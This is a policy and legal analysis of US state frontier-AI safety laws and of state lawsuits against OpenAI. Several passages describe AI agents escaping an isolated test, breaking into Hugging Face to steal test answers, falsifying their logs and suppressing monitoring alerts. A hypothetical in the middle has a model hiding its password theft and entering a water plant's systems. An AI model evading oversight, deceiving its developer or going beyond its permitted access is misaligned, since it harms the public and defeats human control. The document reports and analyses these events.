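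Part of the legal dispute was also specific to discrimination. The Justice Department's equal protection argument depended on demographic disparities and the diversity exemption, and a law about biological weapons or loss of control has no equivalent of either. The judge let the department join the case because the Civil Rights Act gives it a right to join certain equal protection cases, so it would need another legal basis to join a lawsuit without such a claim. A developer could still challenge a frontier safety law on speech, commerce or vagueness grounds, but no court has ruled on those claims in the Colorado case either.

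There is also no evidence on how the 2024 Act would have worked, because Colorado replaced it before its effects could be observed. It might have reduced discrimination at a reasonable cost, or mostly produced paperwork.

### Staff, money and technical access

Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement SB 26-189 in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two working days a week. The law covers seven parts of the economy. This small addition to the department's staff might be enough to help with rules and complaints, but testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities would take specialists, computing power and access that only the developer can give.

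Budgets also limit what legislatures pass. CAID reports that three Colorado proposals to use AI against wildfires failed in the appropriations process, although the public strongly supported their aim. A criminal ban on one kind of deepfake is cheaper to start because the state already has police and prosecutors to enforce it.

The states with frontier safety laws partly fit this explanation. California, New York and Illinois all have full-time legislatures, but so do seven states without such a law. The three states are also large and Democratic-led, so it's hard to tell how much staffing contributed.

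Legislatures that lack expertise can also assign the technical work to others, as California does with developers and Illinois with outside auditors. Limited capacity therefore better explains why frontier safety laws rely on disclosure and audits than why most states have no such law. Officials still need to know enough to recognise a poor assessment, and requiring assessments by law doesn't give them that knowledge.

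### Copying and the location of developers

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of policies from one government to another. A bill that another state has already drafted and debated saves a lot of work for a legislature with few staff. It also gives supporters some evidence that the idea can pass. Companion chatbot laws spread this way in 2026.

Copying can spread any kind of law, but narrow laws have succeeded more often, so states have more of them to copy. Frontier safety laws have spread from California and New York to Illinois. Rodriguez and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, wrote identical versions of the broad Colorado bill, hoping other states or Congress would use it. Connecticut's governor threatened a veto while Colorado's bill was nearing its final votes, so Colorado went ahead alone.

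Most states have no frontier developer within their borders, which might make the subject seem remote to their legislators. But New York and Illinois legislated even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. A developer also doesn't have to be based in a state to be covered by its law. Colorado applied its AI law to companies doing business in the state, and the company that sued has its headquarters in Palo Alto, California. A local industry can even make legislation harder, because legislators may worry about losing jobs and tax revenue.

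### Federal pressure

President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed federal officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws and to consider withholding broadband money from states that passed them. It also listed subjects that the federal government should leave alone, including child safety and data centres. If states were responding to the order, fewer should have passed AI laws in 2026, and they should have shifted their attention to the protected subjects.

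Brennen found signs of both. The number of states passing AI laws fell from 39 to 29, partly because of the legislative calendar, and legislators turned towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection.

The shift in subjects is also ambiguous. California and New York had passed their first companion chatbot laws before the order, and concern about children using chatbots was already growing. The number of data centre laws rose only from 27 to 28 between the same half-year periods, although the newer laws were stricter. Consumer protection isn't among the protected subjects that Brennen names. He thinks child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention without the order.

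He also compared the states that had passed AI laws with those that hadn't. Similar shares of Democratic-led and Republican-led states had passed them, so party control didn't clearly explain the difference. If the threat to broadband money mattered, states with more to lose should have been more cautious. At first, the funding figures seemed to fit. States without a new AI law averaged $920.9 million, compared with $742.2 million for states with one.

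But California had not yet passed an AI law in 2026, and Brennen calculated that moving it to the other group would bring the averages much closer, to $873.7 million and $779.6 million. His article assigns the higher figure to states with AI laws, but the arithmetic works only if the labels are swapped and California received about $1.9 billion. In that case, moving California cuts the gap from about $179 million to $94 million without reversing it. Because the difference depends so heavily on one large state, it is poor evidence that the funding threat worked.

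Even a clear difference between the two groups would not have proved that federal pressure caused it. The order applied to every state at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Broadband grants also vary with a state's size and its number of poorly connected homes, and either could be linked to how its legislature works. Counts of enacted laws miss bills that legislators weakened, withdrew or never introduced because of a federal threat. To find those, researchers would need to interview legislators and compare drafts from before and after the order.

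The order of events in Colorado leaves unclear how much federal pressure contributed to the effort to replace the state's AI Act. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort partly to outside pressure. But the working group first met before the executive order, and its draft came out after the order and before the Justice Department went to court. Federal pressure could have influenced the draft, but Polis had been asking for changes since 2024.

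## Which states have legislated on catastrophic risk, and what do their laws require?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to assess and disclose catastrophic risk. Connecticut has a much narrower law that protects employees who report it. All four states legislated after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature had passed in August 2024.

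### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model and keep the ability to shut it down completely, known as the "kill switch" requirement. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

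If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on that computing power could have faced a first penalty of up to $10 million.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that its rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security". Still, he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it rested on evidence.

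He then asked a group of AI researchers to recommend an approach. Their June 2025 report prioritized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53 turned those recommendations into law. Newsom approved it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026.

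The objections in the veto message apply almost as well to SB 53. It has the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill, and its revenue threshold concentrates the main duties on even fewer companies. It also doesn't distinguish between high-risk and low-risk settings. SB 53 differs mainly in what it requires of developers. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and much lower penalties. Newsom probably changed his mind more because of what the law requires than because of which models it covers.

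Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. They dropped a plan for outside audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts some duties on every frontier developer and more on those with revenues above $500 million. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

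A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could use to run it. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

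The legislature let each developer decide how much risk is too much, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. If a company promises not to release a model with a certain capability until it has added safeguards, for example, that promise is binding. A company that promises little has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking. Companies can also change their promises, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

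#### Incident reports

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
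- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the country, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. That is a serious gap in a system meant to give early warning, because the state could do far more if it learned of the theft before anyone used the model.

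Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will instead get an anonymised yearly summary. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

#### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The section protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

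An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee proves that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An accountant who discovered the same danger would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because assessing such risks isn't an accountant's job.

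Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

The state also has no routine way to check what developers tell it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That seems right for the framework, since SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but doesn't give the state access to the model.

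#### Federal standards as a substitute

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then choose to meet the federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules, even if it reports nothing to California. If it violates the federal standard, it also violates SB 53. The law's duties on frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblowers still apply.

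### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or escaping human control, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

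OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but argued that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe this model could do.

The disagreement was therefore about what OpenAI's own document meant. If the attorney general took such a case to court, a judge would have to interpret a company policy almost like a statute, and vague drafting would help the company that wrote it. The Midas Project can publish its criticism and complain to the state, but it can't bring a case for civil penalties.

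### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the original act only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

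The original version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly safety reviews. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and replaced most of the text with California's. The computing and revenue thresholds match California's, as do the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

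New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours after it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which makes it easier for a company to argue that it was still investigating.

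The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with this office identifying their owners and contacts before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They also share the office's running costs, so the state can pay for specialist staff without taking money from other programmes. The cost of such staff is one reason states are reluctant to regulate frontier models.

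The office can make rules, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature, so a future administration could make the act considerably stricter. Unlike California's act, New York's has no section protecting whistleblowers, so employees have to rely on other laws.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

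SB 315 combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and fees. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly audit. A large developer must hire a third-party auditor that has experience using experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

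The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section on frameworks and disclosure, but doesn't have to test the model or decide whether the company's safety thresholds are sensible, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework. The audit would still be useful in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because someone outside the company would have seen the internal records. But the developer can redact trade secrets and security information even from the copy it gives the attorney general.

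Illinois's whistleblower section is harder to enforce than California's. Retaliation isn't one of the violations that carry a civil penalty, and SB 315 gives employees no new right to sue, so they would probably have to use Illinois's existing Whistleblower Act.

Illinois accepts federal standards more broadly than the other two states do. A developer that follows a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole act, including the duty to publish a framework. That standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. New York accepts federal standards only for incident reporting, and the developer must still send the state copies of its federal reports.

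The three statutes compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
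| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large developers | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Same, plus registration and fees | Same, plus registration, fees and a yearly audit |
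| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
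| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for registration |

### An incident under all three laws

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states and uses a new model for internal research. On Monday, March 1, 2027, its staff notice gaps in the logs of the model's activity. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, they find that the model deleted entries to hide its attempts to get passwords for other computer systems. The model did this during ordinary work, not a test. The company concludes that the model deceived it in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, so the event is a critical safety incident.

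At 3 p.m. on Friday, the staff discover that the model has used one of the passwords to enter the control system of a water treatment plant, where it could poison the supply at any moment. The company then has these deadlines:

- **Friday, March 5, 10 a.m.** Reports are due in New York and Illinois, 72 hours after the company had enough evidence for a reasonable belief. The Illinois report goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
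- **Saturday, March 6, 3 p.m.** The company must have told a suitable authority about the danger to the water supply. One call to the right police or public safety agency may satisfy all three laws, because none of them requires a separate 24-hour notice to the state's AI regulator.
- **Wednesday, March 17.** California's report is due, 15 days after the discovery on Tuesday.

The New York and Illinois reports are due before the company learns about the water plant. All three laws allow a developer to amend a report when it learns more, but none requires it to. The police might therefore know about the plant while the officials responsible for frontier AI in New York and Illinois know only about the deleted logs. A sensible company would tell those officials too, and the agencies could ask questions.

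None of the three laws explicitly requires the company to switch the model off or warn the public. The company's own framework might require a shutdown, in which case failing to follow it would be a separate violation. If the company missed all three reports and had no earlier violations, the maximum penalties for those reports would total $3 million, or 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which a company becomes a large developer.

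Had the same thing happened in March 2026, the company would have owed a report only to California.

### What Connecticut's SB 5 requires

Connecticut enacted SB 5 on May 27, 2026. The law firm Hunton's *Connecticut signs comprehensive AI bill into law* (2026) lists "frontier model governance" among the law's subjects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* mentions only whistleblower protections for frontier AI, and the statute supports this narrower description.

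Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees for certain reports about catastrophic risk. Developers must also tell employees their rights. By January 1, 2027, large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. The section doesn't require a safety framework, an incident report to the state or an audit. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) gives the section the heading "Frontier Developer Employee Whistleblower Protections."

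Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower. It covers help with weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, but omits a model evading the control of its developer or user, which the other states include. It would still cover a model that escaped control and then carried out a cyberattack, if the damage were large enough.

Connecticut's maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaches of California's disclosure rules. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to stop the violation, which may matter more to a large developer than the fine. In the water plant example, the company would not have to report the incident to Connecticut, but the state's law might protect an employee who raised the alarm internally.

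### California's auditor laws and Newsom's order

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI verifiers and auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405 sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for AI auditors. Newsom's summary of both laws in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) doesn't mention any duty for developers to hire a verifier or auditor.

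Illinois requires an audit, but SB 315 has no system for certifying auditors, and its only test of their expertise is "demonstrated competence". A developer could perhaps hire a California-certified organisation to do the Illinois audit, which would give Illinois some assurance about quality without the cost of running its own certification scheme.

The executive order, issued on September 18, followed reports that people had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI and that AI agents had defeated companies' security protocols. It directs state agencies to draft new safety rules and revives the idea of a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a kill switch two years earlier.

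Some of the SB 1047 provisions that Newsom rejected in 2024 have returned. He has taken up the kill switch himself, and Illinois has adopted a version of the yearly audit. The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk has not returned. New York's original RAISE Act contained such a ban, but the 2026 amendment removed it. SB 1047's ban was its most demanding provision because it would have let the state challenge a developer's decision to release a model even if the developer had followed its own framework.

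An executive order directs state agencies and doesn't by itself impose new duties on private companies. To make a kill switch compulsory, California would need either a new law or an existing one that gives an agency the power to require it. By early December, Newsom was planning another order to let agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before the legislature passes them, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Xavier Becerra, who is waiting to succeed him, will have a large say in whether either order has any effect.

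### Why did OpenAI change its position?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and argued that the federal government should make the rules for frontier AI. In 2026, it supported SB 315 in Illinois, as did Anthropic, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI also asked California for stronger rules.

One reason for the change may be that the bills had become much easier to accept. SB 315 doesn't allow Illinois to stop a release, and its penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Many of its requirements match what the leading developers were already doing. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major companies were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them gave enough information. A law of this kind requires relatively little new work from such a company and forces less careful competitors to meet the same standard.

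OpenAI also had reason to worry about 50 different sets of rules. If each new state copies most of its law from California's, a developer can reuse nearly all of its compliance work. OpenAI's idea of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states create a national standard, depends on this copying. Copying might also make a federal law easier to pass, since Congress would have a tested text to start from. Before signing SB 315, Pritzker also called for federal action, saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation".

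A less flattering explanation is that costly rules protect companies already big enough to afford them. OpenAI can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and safety staff over billions of dollars in revenue. A rival that has just passed $500 million would have to pay for much the same work from a far smaller budget, and might stay below one of the thresholds or sell itself to a larger company.

The thresholds weaken this objection, at least for now. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a safety framework or an audit. California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself, so a start-up that adapts another company's model with little additional computing isn't covered. Illinois's definition is less explicit, and a small company there might want legal advice.

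The thresholds can also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. In SB 53, the legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. If states extended the same duties to those companies, the advantage for OpenAI and its largest rivals would grow.

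OpenAI could sincerely want stronger safety rules and also benefit from them commercially. The effect on competition depends mostly on the fixed cost of compliance. The most expensive new requirement may be the Illinois audit, which doesn't begin until 2028.

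## Can states act on frontier risk without new AI laws?

A state with no frontier safety law can still sue a frontier developer under generally applicable law, meaning law that doesn't single out AI. Florida's attorney general did so in June 2026, when he sued OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, his claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence (careless conduct that injures someone), strict liability (responsibility for a dangerous product even without carelessness) and public nuisance (conduct that endangers or obstructs the public). Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot by mid-November.

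Those suits concern a product that people were already using. A catastrophe could also begin while a company is still testing a model. In July 2026, a test at OpenAI went badly wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had left a test environment that should have been isolated. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

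The hack did not lead to an incident report under SB 53, California's frontier safety law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". The hack apparently caused no injury or catastrophic harm, so only the law's deception category could have applied.

That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI was testing hacking, and Mission Local reports that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so the state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. It would also have needed evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. The same doubt will arise under New York's act starting in January. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but he was running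 for Congress and had an interest in being proved right.

The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and gave outside investigators access. But OpenAI limited the review by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to an 18-day period, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Officials who wanted to know whether OpenAI had been careless needed legal power to demand its records.

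### Fifteen attorneys general and a subpoena

On August 3, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and her counterparts in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes all the signatories as Republicans. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, but did not name a particular statute (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to keep all relevant records and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one "in a controlled and responsible way".

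The letter couldn't compel OpenAI to stop testing. The warning about records had more legal weight, since a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence it expects to need in a lawsuit.

Three weeks later, Alabama, which had signed the letter, issued a subpoena (an order to produce records) as part of an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is examining whether OpenAI's failure to ensure that its products were safe broke consumer law.

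Alabama has no frontier safety law, but its Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, which cover documents on the July test, its safety measures, the unreleased model and any earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents. The state also asked for the names of every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. SB 53 entitles California's emergency office to much less. The office receives incident reports and risk summaries written by the developer, not the underlying records that Alabama demanded.

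OpenAI can challenge a subpoena or answer it narrowly, and a state may then have to ask a court to enforce it. California has alleged that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation of OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO, notes that he already had a binding agreement with the company. OpenAI had made security commitments in 2025 before he cleared its restructuring, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. California could ask for those commitments because OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorney general polices the use of charitable assets. The state wouldn't have the same basis for seeking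 commitments from a developer that has always been an ordinary business.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping.

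Bonta also describes similar intrusions discovered later, including some into foreign government databases that held health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide those details.

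The state is seeking civil penalties and an order making OpenAI change its practices. Boone reports that it also wants the company to give up profits from the conduct. Barmann (2026) writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state is seeking damages, which compensate someone for a loss, but the complaint's title mentions only court-ordered remedies and civil penalties, which punish a violation.

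OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions. Other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, have also reported incidents. This may help OpenAI argue that even a careful developer can lose control of an agent, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI ignored warnings and broke its own policies. The company also supports tighter rules for the whole industry, and asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

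#### Why SB 53 is missing from the title page

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53, even though that law had been in force for more than six months when the incident happened. Bonta doesn't appear to have publicly explained why.

The most likely reason is that the state office that receives incident reports had said in August that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident, so Bonta could hardly accuse the company of failing to do so. He could have used another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. But he would need to show that the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its framework, and he says the company has withheld information.

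The older laws also suit Bonta's aims better. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while he mainly wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

### Unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly by arguing that OpenAI violated it. Unfairness is more open-ended, and one test courts have used weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

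The deception claim is probably the easiest for a court to handle, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did. OpenAI might answer that its assurances were general statements of intent, which no reasonable customer would take as a guarantee.

Even if the state clearly won on its deception claim, the tests might not become safer, because OpenAI could comply by promising less, as it could under SB 53. To make OpenAI improve its safeguards, the state needs to show that the testing itself was unlawful, unfair or a public nuisance.

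The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law has long capped civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single breach of SB 53. A court that treated each misled customer as a separate violation would quickly pass 400. If it counted each misleading statement once, the penalty could be trivial for OpenAI.

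### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is an old remedy for conditions such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. To win under California law, Bonta has to prove that:

1. OpenAI's testing created a condition that harms health or interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property.
2. The condition affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time.
3. The interference is substantial, and unreasonable when weighed against the usefulness of the conduct.
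4. OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

The court can then order abatement, which means that the company has to remove the danger or pay for its removal.

States have tried to extend this remedy to modern products, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was harmful. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of a legal product, and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California has the more favourable precedent, but Oklahoma is one of the 15 states behind the August letter, and a court in another of those states might follow its ruling.

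#### Causation

Critics argue that broad nuisance suits blame companies for what other people do. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Abuse of Public Nuisance Tort Litigation Is the Real Nuisance* warns that the same reasoning could make a brewery liable for drunk drivers. It argues that courts should keep treating a criminal's intervening act as a break in the chain of causation.

That objection is weak in the Hugging Face case. The agents were running in OpenAI's own research environment, on a task the company had set, so no customer or criminal was using them. OpenAI could still dispute whether the safeguards Bonta wants would have prevented the intrusion.

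The objection would be much stronger if a terrorist used a released model to help make a weapon, because the developer would no longer control what happened and the terrorist's crime would be the most immediate cause of the deaths. Nuisance law therefore fits a developer's loss of control over its own AI agents better than it fits misuse by other people, although both can be catastrophic.

#### Harm that hasn't happened yet

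An attack on one company is not obviously an injury to the public, and Hugging Face could sue for its own losses. Bonta's case therefore depends on a wider danger to everyone who relies on internet-connected computers. Barmann cites the state's fears for power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, though none of these has suffered the kind of disaster the state fears.

Courts can order a company to stop before the worst harm occurs, but they need good evidence that harm is likely. Bonta has some, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems more than once. Boone also reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A judge might still find that the danger has passed if OpenAI proves that its new safeguards work. OpenAI will know far more than the state about whether they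 work, so the dispute over records could affect the result as much as the legal arguments.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed a much more ambitious case in the same court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI from developing or releasing new AI models. The freeze would last until safety guardrails and public accountability were in place, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026). In a message reposted by Sommer (2026), Public Citizen says the court only has to "apply existing law".

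Both cases use past incidents as evidence of future danger. But Bonta is challenging the way one company tests its models, while the nonprofits want five companies to stop developing new ones. The nonprofits rely partly on warnings by the companies' own executives that AI could destroy humanity. Those warnings make it awkward for the defendants to call the risk fanciful, but they are predictions about AI in general and don't prove that a particular model at Google or Meta is about to hurt anyone.

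The nonprofits may also have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue. To sue for public nuisance in California, a private plaintiff must have suffered a special injury, different from the public's. An advocacy group that fears the same catastrophe as everyone else would struggle to meet that test. The attorney general doesn't have to meet it, because his job is to protect the public.

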